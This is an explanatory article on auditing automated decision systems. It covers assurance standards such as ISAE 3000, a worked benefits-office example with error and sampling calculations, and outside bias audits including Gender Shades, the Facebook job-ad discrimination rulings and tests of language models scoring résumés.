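# The Role of the Auditor in Assuring Automated Decision Systems

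## What an audit is and what an automated decision gives it to examine

In an audit, someone able to judge independently gathers evidence about a system or an organisation, assesses it against stated criteria and reports a finding. Auditors examine companies' accounts and governments' spending. Over the past decade or so, the practice has spread to software that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as which job applicants get an interview, which borrowers get credit and which benefit claims an official checks further. Those who call for such audits want assurance, meaning the justified confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to people who did not do the checking.

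The word "audit" came to this field from both social science and finance. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa traces AI audits to studies that social scientists began in the 1960s to find out whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. Auditors in that tradition usually work without the cooperation of the organisation they study, whereas a financial auditor works with records that the company has to hand over. Someone who demands "an audit" of an algorithm may mean either kind, and the two lead to quite different expectations about access and payment.

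### The parts of an audit

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims in a year, a model flags 1,000 of them for investigation, and the national audit office decides to examine the arrangement. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the shared rulebook of state audit offices, sets out the basic parts of every such examination. The benefits office is the responsible party, meaning that it is accountable for what happens there. The audit office is the auditor, and the intended users are its readers, here parliament and the public. The subject matter is what the auditor examines, in this case how the office chooses claims to investigate. The criteria are the benchmarks for judging it, such as benefits law, discrimination law, or the office's published promise that an officer reads each file before any payment stops. The auditor collects evidence, compares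 it with the criteria and states a conclusion.

The office may measure its own performance and publish a claim, which the auditor then tests, or the auditor may do the measuring. In both cases the auditor can offer more or less assurance, but never absolute assurance.

Two of these parts are missing more often than the rest when the subject is an algorithm. One is a user of the report other than the responsible party. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), requires at least one such user. If a manager hires an expert to review a model and is the only person who reads the result, the expert's work is advice rather than assurance. If the report also goes to the board, the board can count as the user, even though it belongs to the same organisation.

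The other is the criteria, which ICAEW wants to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, so that a second auditor with the same evidence would judge in much the same way. Two auditors could disagree about whether a system meets "The model must be fair", but they can check "An officer must read the file before a payment stops" by looking in the case records and counting. *Auditing algorithms*, a paper by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), found that algorithm auditing outside heavily regulated sectors such as aviation mostly lacked agreed benchmarks of this kind. It concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice".

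An audit's criteria also limit what the auditor can conclude. *Towards algorithm auditing*, a guest post on the OECD's AI site, gives the example of New York City's hiring law, which requires an audit only for bias. A system that passes has met that law's test, but passing is not evidence that it complies with any other requirement.

### Who performs it

Auditors commonly classify audits by how the examiner is related to the organisation being examined. The international standards body ISO uses "first-party" for an audit that an organisation conducts on itself, or has someone conduct on its behalf (*Guidelines for auditing management systems*, 2026). A second-party audit is conducted by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer checking a supplier. A third-party audit is conducted by an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification company or a government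 agency. The benefits office's internal audit unit would conduct first-party audits. The office would conduct a second-party audit if it inspected the company that sold it the model.

Researchers who study AI audits use the same words differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the field, classifies contractors as second parties and keeps "third-party" for people with no contractual tie to the target. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) divides auditors into internal and external, and counts those with a contract as internal. If a software vendor selects and pays a certification company, ISO would call the company's audit third-party, *Who Audits the Auditors?* would call it second-party, and *AI auditing* would call it internal.

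These labels affect reputations. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid academics to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, and several of its employees co-authored the resulting paper. When the company marketed the work as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter. Asking who paid the auditor and who could stop publication is more useful to a reader than relying on the label.

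An insider's audit can still be useful. Birhane and colleagues accept employees of the same company as auditors, provided they are operationally separate from the engineers who built the system. Insiders see more and can get faults repaired. In 2018 it emerged that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But outsiders seldom learn what such reviews find, and Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, give that as one reason the public does not regard internal audits as credible.

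### What the word leaves out

The word "audit" is used loosely. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a law that calls for an "audit" may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous independent review, and the DRCF deliberately uses the word for almost any assessment of an algorithm. Accountants' international rules, which MIA's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022) reproduces for Malaysian practitioners, are stricter. They warn members against using "audit", "review" or "assurance" inappropriately in a report on any other kind of work, because that could confuse readers.

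Evaluation, the practice closest to auditing, covers any test of how a system performs. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) notes that evaluators and auditors can use nearly identical techniques. The two practices differ in who does the work and why. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) would not use the word "audit" for checks that a product team runs on its own product. Birhane and colleagues also exclude studies with no real target, such as a paper on the fairness of a hypothetical algorithm that its authors trained themselves.

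An impact assessment examines what a system could do, or has done, to people and society, whereas an audit checks whether the system meets a benchmark. The assessment may take place before or after the system goes into use, according to SCL's *Ada Lovelace Institute report*, a summary of the London research institute's work on the subject. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) adds that an assessment should include a way to identify who must remedy the harm. Organisations often assess themselves. Canadian federal departments, for example, fill in a questionnaire, and an auditor could later check whether the answers were true.

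A transparency report is the organisation's own account of what it runs and how. Even a full and honest report becomes evidence for an audit only when someone else compares it with the records.

### The system as a chain

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking or classification replaces or materially assists a human decision about a person. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from fixed rules to advanced AI, including systems that only show an officer a score while the officer decides. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct among the covered decisions, so a system like the benefits office's would count even though it never refuses anyone money.

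In the benefits office, the chain begins with data: the claim forms and the results of earlier investigations used to train the model. The model gives each new claim a score between 0 and 100, and the office flags every claim above a threshold of 70. An officer then looks at each flagged claim and decides whether to investigate. The chain ends with an appeal route for claimants who think the office got it wrong.

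Each step can improve or worsen the result. If officers in earlier years rarely investigated self-employed people, the model has few examples of their false claims to learn from. If the office lowers the threshold to 60, it may flag 2,000 claims instead of 1,000 without any change to the model. Officers who spend half an hour on each flag will catch mistakes that officers with two minutes will miss. An auditor who tested only the model would give an office the same rating however carefully its officers reviewed the flags. The DRCF's regulators therefore look at what they call the "decision architecture", which includes human review, the information that people receive and the safeguards around the software.

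A decision about a person comes out of the whole chain, so an audit of one link cannot support a conclusion about the decision. A narrower audit is faster, though, and its findings are harder to dispute. Bogen observes that a test against one defined metric often moves an organisation to act, while a broad inquiry finds problems that nobody thought to measure.

Different organisations usually control different links. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines the provider as the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sold the benefits office its model, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. An office that built its own model would be both. The split makes auditing harder because the company knows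 how it trained the model but may not know what threshold the office chose, while the office knows what its officers do with a flag but may never have seen the training data.

### Counting the decisions

In the example, 8,000 of the 10,000 claims come from people born in the country and 2,000 from people born abroad. The model flags 600 claims from the native-born and 400 from the foreign-born.

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. In hiring, that outcome is getting picked. Here it is having a claim that the model does not flag, so the selection rate is 92.5% for the native-born (7,400 of 8,000 claims) and 80% for the foreign-born (1,600 of 2,000).

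Selection rates do not measure whether the flags were right. Suppose officers investigate all 1,000 flagged claims and find 400 incorrect and 600 correct. The 600 are false positives, correct claims that the model flagged. A false negative is an incorrect claim that the model did not flag. The office cannot count false negatives from its investigation files, because it never investigated the other 9,000 claims, so it has to estimate them by checking a sample. If it draws 900 of those claims at random and finds 20 incorrect, the best estimate is about 200 false negatives among the 9,000.

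| | Incorrect claim | Claim in order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 (false positives) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | about 200 (false negatives) | about 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | about 600 | about 9,400 | 10,000 |

The same 600 false positives can seem serious or tolerable, depending on how the error rate is calculated. They make up 60% of all flags, but only about 6% of the 9,400 claimants whose claims were in order were wrongly flagged. Both figures are correct, so an auditor who reports one of them has to make clear which it is. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of a score that American courts used to predict reoffending, which found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants.

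### What people ask of the auditor

Lawmakers, campaigners and boards tend to ask the auditor about transparency, bias and accountability, often all at once, but in the benefits office examining each one is a separate job.

For transparency, the auditor would check whether claimants are told, in words they can understand, that a score played a part in their case, and whether the office's public description matches what happens. The auditor needs the notices, the threshold actually in force and the logs of what officers saw on their screens. If the office announces that "a human makes every decision" but, according to the logs, officers confirm flags in four seconds each, the auditor can report the discrepancy as a finding.

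An auditor can assess bias only if someone holds each claimant's place of birth, or a reasonable estimate of it, along with the investigation results for each group and a random sample of unflagged claims. The auditor can then compare errors and selection rates across groups, usually dividing one group's selection rate by another's to get an impact ratio. People disagree about how much of the model itself the auditor must examine. The auditor would also have to judge what a gap between 92.5% and 80% means.

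Accountability concerns whether anyone must answer for the result. The auditor can establish whether the office has put a named official in charge of the system, replies to appeals, and has repaid people whose payments were wrongly stopped. An audit cannot supply these things where they are missing. Diakopoulos describes audits as producing information that courts, legislators or citizens' groups must then use. The DRCF heard that audits sometimes lead to too little action, particularly because the people affected have no means of redress.

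People who agree on all of this still disagree about the auditor's purpose. Accountants want the auditor to give a formal conclusion on a stated claim, much as auditors do with a company's accounts. Outside researchers want to test the system's outputs themselves, with or without the owner's consent. Standard-setters want to define a sound system and a well-run organisation, and have independent bodies certify those that conform. Public auditors examine how government uses algorithms and report to parliament on whether it does so lawfully and well. Critics warn that an audit with loose criteria and a friendly auditor can make a bad system seem trustworthy.

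## The accountant's view: assurance on a stated claim

Accountants give formal conclusions on many subjects besides company accounts, such as greenhouse-gas figures and how well cloud providers protect customers' data. People who want the profession to audit algorithms think automated decision systems can be treated the same way, with an organisation making a claim about its system and an accountant testing that claim.

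In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) draw on their experience working for a company that sells such audits. They observe that most laws and bills that call for AI audits give little guidance on method, so auditors work out their own and quality varies. Financial auditors already have rules on what counts as enough evidence, who may sign a report and what the file must contain. Lam and colleagues propose borrowing from those rules and having the auditor publish both the criteria and the result.

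The general rules are in ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) requires one partner to take responsibility for the whole engagement. That partner must be trained in assurance and know enough about the subject to answer for the conclusion. An accountant who cannot read model code may hire a data scientist, but must check the expert's competence and objectivity and judge whether the work is adequate. The accountant remains fully responsible for the conclusion. The team must also keep a file from which an experienced outsider could understand what it did and why, including how it dealt with evidence that conflicted with its conclusion.

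Accountants who break such rules can lose their licence, whereas a consultant who runs a sloppy bias test has no licence to lose. A client harmed by an accountant's careless report can also sue. The argument does not depend on reserving this work for accountants, because other competent practitioners may also use ISAE 3000 if they follow ethics and quality-control rules at least as demanding.

### Two levels of assurance

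A practitioner can offer reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance requires enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance involves less work and more risk, but it must still raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount. Practitioners do not normally put a percentage on either level.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
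|---|---|---|
| Typical work on the benefits model | Testing controls, recomputing scores, checking a sample of case files | Interviewing staff, reading documents, looking for odd trends in monthly figures |
| Form of the conclusion | The statement is correct in all material respects | Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong |
| American name | Examination | Review |

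A hurried reader can easily mistake the second conclusion for the first, so a limited-assurance report has to include a warning that the assurance is "substantially lower" than an engagement at the higher level would have given. A practitioner who finds signs of a material error can no longer rely on a few interviews and must investigate until the matter is clear.

The American names come from the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which follow much the same logic. These standards also cover a third service, agreed-upon procedures, in which the client and the accountant agree on a list of checks and the accountant reports the results without drawing a conclusion. Under ISAE 3000, this is not assurance. A firm that calculates a set of ratios for a client and reports only the numbers may be providing only this service, so readers should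 check whether the practitioner states a conclusion.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose the benefits office publishes a statement about its claims model for 2026 and hires an accounting firm to give reasonable assurance on it. The office states that:

- only versions of the model that the head of claims had approved scored any claims;
- each score came from the claimant's own recorded data;
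- the office flagged only claims that scored above the approved threshold of 70;
- an officer read every flagged file before any payment stopped;
- staff compared the flags with the results of investigations every month.

Before accepting the work, the firm must be satisfied that it is independent, that its team has the right skills and that it can get the evidence. If the company that sold the model refuses to open its records, and the firm expects this to prevent it from reaching a conclusion, the firm must turn down the assurance engagement unless a law obliges it to accept. The office could make the audit possible by dropping the claims that depend on those records, but readers would learn less from it.

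The firm then examines the criteria. To test the claim "An officer read every flagged file", it needs a definition of "read". The office and the firm might agree that an officer has read a file if the officer opened the claimant's documents and recorded a reason for the decision. The definition must be available to readers, who may think it too generous. The criteria must also be neutral, so the office cannot define reading as opening the case for one second just because its officers can meet that standard.

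Next, the firm assesses the risks by working out how each claim could be false. The vendor might install an update overnight. A feed from the tax authority might arrive with blank income fields, which the model would read as zero. Officers with a backlog might click through flags without opening anything. For reasonable assurance, the firm must check for itself that the staff's safeguards exist, rather than rely on what the staff say about them.

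Much of the remaining work is testing controls, the routines that prevent or catch errors. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must get evidence that controls worked in practice if the practitioner intends to rely on them or if other procedures alone would not give enough evidence. With 10,000 automated scores in a year, the firm will probably need to rely on some controls.

For change management, the firm takes the list of changes from the server's log, since staff compiling a list might omit the awkward ones. It then matches each change to a test result and an approval dated before release. Varun Prasad, writing for ISACA, an association of IT auditors, argues that a fellow programmer's approval after a code review is not enough and that someone with the proper authority must sign off each deployment.

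Data lineage is the path data takes from its source to the model. The firm picks some scores and follows the income figure behind each one back to the claim form or tax record, checking that nobody lost or altered it on the way. To check access, the firm lists the accounts that can change the model or the threshold and looks for former employees, shared passwords and people who can both write a change and release it.

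Overrides are cases where an officer departs from the model's suggestion. The firm checks that officers gave reasons and that supervisors reviewed them. It also looks at the number of overrides. If officers made none, sending all 1,000 flagged claims to investigation, and 600 turned out to be in order, the firm would want to know whether anyone had been reading the files. For monitoring, it checks that the monthly comparisons took place, that the chosen measures could detect a decline in accuracy, and that someone acted when the figures worsened.

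The firm also recomputes some scores, which auditors call reperformance. It runs the stored data for 60 claims through an archived copy of the approved model and compares the results with the scores on file. If they match, the firm has good evidence that the approved model produced those scores. The test does not show whether the scores were any good, because a badly trained model would repeat its mistakes.

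### What 60 clean files can show

To test the claim about officers, the firm draws 60 of the 1,000 flagged files at random. In all 60, the officer read the file before any payment stopped. The sample therefore has no deviations, the auditors' term for files that break the rule.

If the true deviation rate among all flagged files were *p*, the chance of drawing 60 clean ones would be about (1 − *p*)^60. The firm looks for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

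(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the firm finds no deviations in a sample of 60 files, it can exclude a deviation rate above about 5% with 95% confidence. For a sample with no deviations, dividing three by the sample size gives this limit approximately. Nearly 50 of the year's 1,000 files could still contain deviations, all among those the firm did not read. To exclude a rate above 1%, the firm would need about 300 files without a deviation. A single deviation among the 60 would raise the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

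The limit is also looser for any subgroup of the sample. Foreign-born claimants account for 400 of the 1,000 flags, so about 24 of the 60 sampled files would be theirs. If all 24 were clean, that would rule out only rates above roughly 12% for that group.

This evidence covers only one control in one year. The officers may have read all 60 files carefully and still reached the wrong decision in many of them. The sample contains none of the 9,000 claims the model did not flag, and it gives no information about whether the model flags the right people.

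### From deviations to a conclusion

Now suppose the change log shows that a supervisor lowered the threshold to 60 for 11 days in March without approval. About 300 claims came in during that time. The model flagged 60 of them, but it would have flagged 30 at the usual threshold.

The firm has to decide whether this is material, which broadly means whether it could change the decisions of the statement's readers. The 30 extra flags are only 3% of the year's total, but 30 people came under suspicion because of a threshold nobody had approved. The supervisor could also make the change alone, so the access control was weak all year, even if nobody else took advantage of it. The firm must record the errors it finds, apart from clearly trivial ones, and consider them individually and together. It would probably also look harder for other changes to the threshold.

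If the firm judges the lapse material but confined to those days, it gives a qualified conclusion. The report might read, "Except for the unapproved threshold in force from 3 to 13 March, the office's statement is correct in all material respects." If errors ran through the whole statement, for example because software had been stopping payments all year before any officer looked, the firm would give an adverse conclusion and say that the statement is wrong. If the office had deleted half the year's logs, the firm might have too little evidence to judge whether the statement is correct. It would then qualify its conclusion, decline to give one or, where the law allows, withdraw.

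Investors know roughly how to react to each of these outcomes of an audit of a company's accounts. Lam and colleagues concede that AI auditing has no widely accepted set of outcomes, and that even a simple "pass" may be hard to interpret until people agree on how to use it.

### Auditors inside the organisation

An outside firm may visit once a year, whereas internal auditors work in the organisation all the time. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines their role in its Three Lines Model. In the benefits office, the managers who run the claims model are the first line, and the risk and compliance staff who advise and challenge them are the second. Internal audit is the third, and it answers to the board so that the head of claims cannot suppress a critical report. The IIA's framework for auditing AI, revised in 2024, uses the same division between governance, management and internal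 audit. The IIA's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2026), the description of an August 2026 webinar, warns that traditional audit assumptions may be insufficient where the control logic is inside a model.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, sets out a five-stage internal audit for AI that runs alongside development. For the benefits model, the auditors would start with scoping, where they would ask what the office wants the model for and whom it might harm. In the mapping stage, they would identify the people who build it and the people it affects. They would then collect documents on the training data and the model, test the model for likely failures, and finally weigh the remaining risks and plan how to reduce them. Unlike an auditor who arrives after launch, they could recommend abandoning the model before it scored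 any claimants.

That timing is the main attraction of the process. Its weakness is that auditors judge the system against the company's own principles, and the company's managers decide what to do with the findings. Raji and colleagues illustrated the process with hypothetical cases, so their paper does not show how often managers would accept an unwelcome recommendation.

Outside auditors can use internal auditors' work. Under ISAE 3000 they must first consider whether the internal auditors have enough standing to be objective, whether they are competent and systematic, and whether their work suits the purpose. Lam and colleagues favour having the organisation do the testing and the outside auditor verify it. This arrangement costs less, and they argue that auditors who run a test may be too involved in it to judge its rigour. They also acknowledge that an auditor who tests the system directly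 is less likely to approve someone else's work without scrutiny.

### What the standard-setters have issued

No international assurance standard deals specifically with algorithms. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes ISAE 3000, and its work on AI has mostly concerned AI as a tool for auditors. Its *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2025) groups the board's technology concerns under nine themes, none of which is assurance on an AI system. In March 2026 the board agreed to gather information on assurance for other specific subjects, but the only example in its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) is the digital tagging of company reports.

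The board may address AI systems later. IAASB and IESBA's *Joint IESBA and IAASB Stakeholder Survey* (2026), a consultation on strategy for 2028 to 2031, mentions assurance over AI governance as work that might grow. Australia's standard-setter replied that existing principles, with some guidance, could cover AI, and that detailed rules would take a long time to write and might soon be out of date. IAASB's web page *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* now lists "potential new or evolving assurance engagements" as a topic to watch. The board's new series of guides, due for completion in 2027, covers the AI tools that audit firms use in their own work.

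Similarly, in the United States, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is considering guidance on the use of generative and agentic AI in audits, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*. In 2025, ISACA instead introduced an AI auditing credential for people who already hold an audit qualification.

Many accounting firms will need outside data scientists for algorithm audits, so a recent change in standards directly affects this work. RSM's *IAASB issues new amendments on using the work of external experts* reports that the IAASB amended its standards in January 2026 to fit new ethics rules on relying on external experts. The amendments apply to ISAE 3000 engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

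Another edition of the IAASB's catalog, *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026), leaves open whether auditors must always understand how their own black-box tools reach their outputs, or whether judging the outputs may sometimes be enough. The same question applies to the client systems they audit, and the profession can hardly claim to have settled it there if it has not done so for software its own firms choose.

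Supporters of the accountants' view can rightly reply that the ISAE 3000 procedure is general on purpose and needs no special version for each new technology. But practitioners also need to know which controls a sound AI system should have. Prasad calls the lack of a mature framework the biggest obstacle to auditing algorithms, and warns that without baseline controls the results could be inconsistent and unreliable. He suggests ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, as one source of controls.

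### Good controls around a harmful model

Suppose every line of the benefits office's statement is true. The head of claims approved each version, the data were accurate, and officers read the files. But the model flags 13% of foreign-born claimants whose claims are in order, compared with 5% of native-born ones. The accounting firm would correctly give a clean conclusion, because the office claimed nothing about who gets flagged.

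Accountants reply that the firm should never have accepted such a statement, because suitable criteria have to be complete and most readers would want to know about wrongful flags. The office could publish its error rates for each group, and the firm could check them against the case files. Lam and colleagues took a similar approach in their criteria for New York City's hiring law. The law requires little beyond a calculation, but their criteria also include a risk assessment and a person who is accountable for bias and has the power to get the product changed. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should check whether the calculation takes page position into account.

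This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on firms being willing to turn clients away. Lam and colleagues admit that little prevents an AI auditor from attracting business with an audit that is easy to pass.

The other difficulty is harder for accountants to answer. Companies and their auditors share a rulebook for recording a sale, although they argue about particular cases. For fairness, experts disagree about the formula itself. If the benefits office were challenged about its wrongful flags, it could reply that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, since 40% of them are right in each. But if about 7,600 native-born and 1,800 foreign-born claimants filed claims that were in order, the office wrongly flagged about 5% of the first group (360 people) and 13% of the second (240 people). Both sides' figures could be correct, and an accountant could verify them all without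 establishing which comparison should count.

Accountants answer that choosing the comparison is not their job. An auditor checks a company's profit without deciding how much profit it should make. Similarly, a legislature or the office itself would choose the measure of fairness, and the auditor would test the system against it. An auditor can decline the work if the criteria are unsuitable. An auditor who discovers the problem only after accepting the work must consider withdrawing and, if they stay, cannot give a clean conclusion.

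That division of labour works well for a claim such as "an officer read every flagged file", and for a fairness measure that a law has defined. It works much less well when nobody with authority has chosen a measure, which is often the case. Lam and colleagues accept that even when a law sets requirements, narrow ones can reduce their kind of audit to ticking boxes. The accounting firm could confirm that the benefits office had reported both the 40% and the 13% accurately, but parliament would still have to decide whether the office should keep using the model.

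## The researcher's view: test the outputs from outside

An accountant's engagement begins when an organisation makes a claim and opens its records. Many computer scientists, social scientists and campaigners think this gives the organisation too much control. If it has something to hide, it can refuse the audit, make a narrow claim or hire a lenient auditor. It has much less control over a researcher who sends inputs to its system and records the outputs. The researcher chooses the question and publishes the answer, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. The test also measures the outputs people receive, which may differ from what the engineers think the system produces.

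*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) begins with a case from the airline industry. American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Its staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the ranking to favour American's own. Agents and competitors worked this out from the outputs alone, because the top result was often a longer and more expensive American flight.

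### Matched applications

The method comes from field experiments on discrimination, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used in the 1970s to measure how landlords treated people of different races. To study hiring, researchers most often write résumés with equal education and experience and randomly assign each one a name more common among white or Black Americans. Because the assignment is random, a difference in replies across many applications must come from the name and what employers read into it. In the best-known example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers responded to 9.65% of those with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

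Researchers can also send actors to apply in person, but two actors differ in more than race, and an actor who expects unfriendly treatment may help cause it. Written applications avoid both problems. The results are simple percentages, which Sandvig and colleagues consider a strength because judges and lawyers can understand them.

These experiments deceive people and waste their time without their consent. Ethics boards have generally accepted this, within limits, because the evidence is important and hard to get otherwise. When a Columbia University professor sent restaurants fake complaints of food poisoning to study their customer service, two dozen owners sued.

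The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among a city's landlords without singling any of them out, whereas a test of a search engine targets one powerful company. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected organised opposition, "particularly so from the guilty".

### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to audit an online platform. In one, the code review, the researcher reads the algorithm itself. American regulators made this possible for airline reservations in 1984, when they required systems like SABRE to disclose their ranking criteria and weights to anyone who asked. Reading code can reveal a rule that favours the owner's products. It is less useful for finding discrimination, because programmers seldom write a line that mentions race, and a system's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. A code review is also the only one of the five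 designs that usually needs the owner's consent or a legal order.

In the second design, the researcher surveys users, who describe what they saw or share their records. This captures real experience without disturbing the platform. But people misremember, the sample may include too few members of the group in question, and without random assignment the researcher cannot easily tell why one group got worse results. Browser tools that save what appears on the screen solve the memory problem. Diakopoulos prefers data donated by real people to data from simulated users because donated data is more realistic and harder for a company to dismiss.

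In a scraping audit, a script sends many queries and saves the results. Research published by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights) tested job sites with gendered search terms such as "lerares" (female teacher). Some searches also returned vacancies for the neutral "docent", which counteracted the bias in the search term. Others returned only jobs advertised with the feminine word. Less often, a typically female title brought up lower-paid jobs. Scraping works well for public information, but a script that does not behave like a person reveals little about how a site treats different people.

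Simulated users, often called sock puppets, are programs that pose as people. They come closest to matched applications, because the researcher can create two accounts that differ only in one trait. They also allow tests of traits that real people may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. The main threat to validity is that the accounts are artificial. The platform may detect them or treat a new account differently from one with ten years of history, and a large number of fake accounts could change the behaviour of the system under test.

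Sandvig and colleagues thought the fifth design, recruited users, was the most promising. The researcher pays people, or finds volunteers, to carry out set tasks and send back the results. Sandvig's team thought a person was less likely than a script to break American computer-access law, although they found it absurd that the law might distinguish between the two. But recruits cost money, and their browsing histories can affect what they see.

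### Naming the vendors

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed how much an outsider could find with only a customer's access. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each face by sex and skin type. They then submitted them to commercial products that guessed a person's sex, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

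Overall, the products were right about 88% to 94% of the time. None had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%. A customer who saw only the overall figure would not have known about this gap.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, cite this episode as evidence that public audits prompt improvements.

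The comparison with Amazon and Kairos supports that reading, but two companies make a small control group, and they were not randomly assigned to it. The named companies also knew what kind of test to prepare for, and a product that does well on clear portraits of politicians may do worse on other images.

### Who sees a job advert

Global Witness, a campaign group, tested how Facebook chooses who sees a job advert. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview with a lawyer for the Dutch complainants, the group paid to advertise real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using gender-neutral words and images. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm* (2023) reports that the group asked Facebook to show each advert to the people most likely to click on it, and specified only that they be adults who were,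 or had recently been, in the country. Facebook's algorithm chose which of those adults saw each advert, and the group read the audience figures from Facebook's own tool for advertisers.

| Test | Advert | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Mechanic | 96% men |
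| France, 2023 | Childcare worker | 94% women |
| France, 2023 | Pilot | 85% men |

The British figures are Global Witness's own, and the Dutch ones appear in Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice from the complainants' law firm. The pattern did not hold for a psychologist advert in India, where only 39% of those who saw it were women, according to CNN reporting reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* (2023).

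Facebook's owner, Meta, replied that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. Global Witness had not tried to do so, and the skew arose after the advertiser had made its choices.

These figures have several possible explanations. Women may have clicked more often on childcare adverts, or other advertisers may have outbid Global Witness for women's attention that day. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, describes a test that rules out more of these explanations. The researchers ran pairs of adverts for jobs that need much the same qualifications but employ different proportions of women, such as delivering pizza and delivering groceries. If women were scarce or expensive to reach, that would affect both adverts equally, so a difference within the pair points to the platform's predictions. They found such differences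 on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) explains that the control for qualifications was important because US employment law allows a skew that reflects legitimate differences in them.

The European equality bodies could assess discrimination without knowing its cause. In French law, indirect discrimination covers a practice that looks neutral but is liable to put some people at a particular disadvantage, and statistics can show that disadvantage. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta "made prohibited discrimination on the grounds of gender", in the translation given by HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's summary of the ruling, the Institute accepted that Global Witness's research established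 a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut. It also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found, and that Meta had not shown that it did so.

France's equality body reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) describes the case without naming the company. The body said the test results gave grounds to presume indirect discrimination, because men were less likely to see adverts for mostly female jobs and women were less likely to see adverts for mostly male ones, which might pay better. It recommended that the platform make its job adverts non-discriminatory within three months. Its decisions are not binding, and Meta rejected this one, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

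Both cases considerably strengthen the researchers' argument. Global Witness never saw Facebook's code and did not have to explain the algorithm. Once it had shown a large enough disparity, Meta, which had the records, had to explain it. An outside audit is strongest under this kind of legal rule, because without such a rule a company can dismiss the figures as unexplained.

### Language models that judge people

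Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can score a résumé or advise on a loan. Researchers can test them much as Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers, by giving a model two versions of an application that differ only in the name and comparing its answers. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues tested five well-known models this way, using about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower. With a fixed cut-off score, these gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

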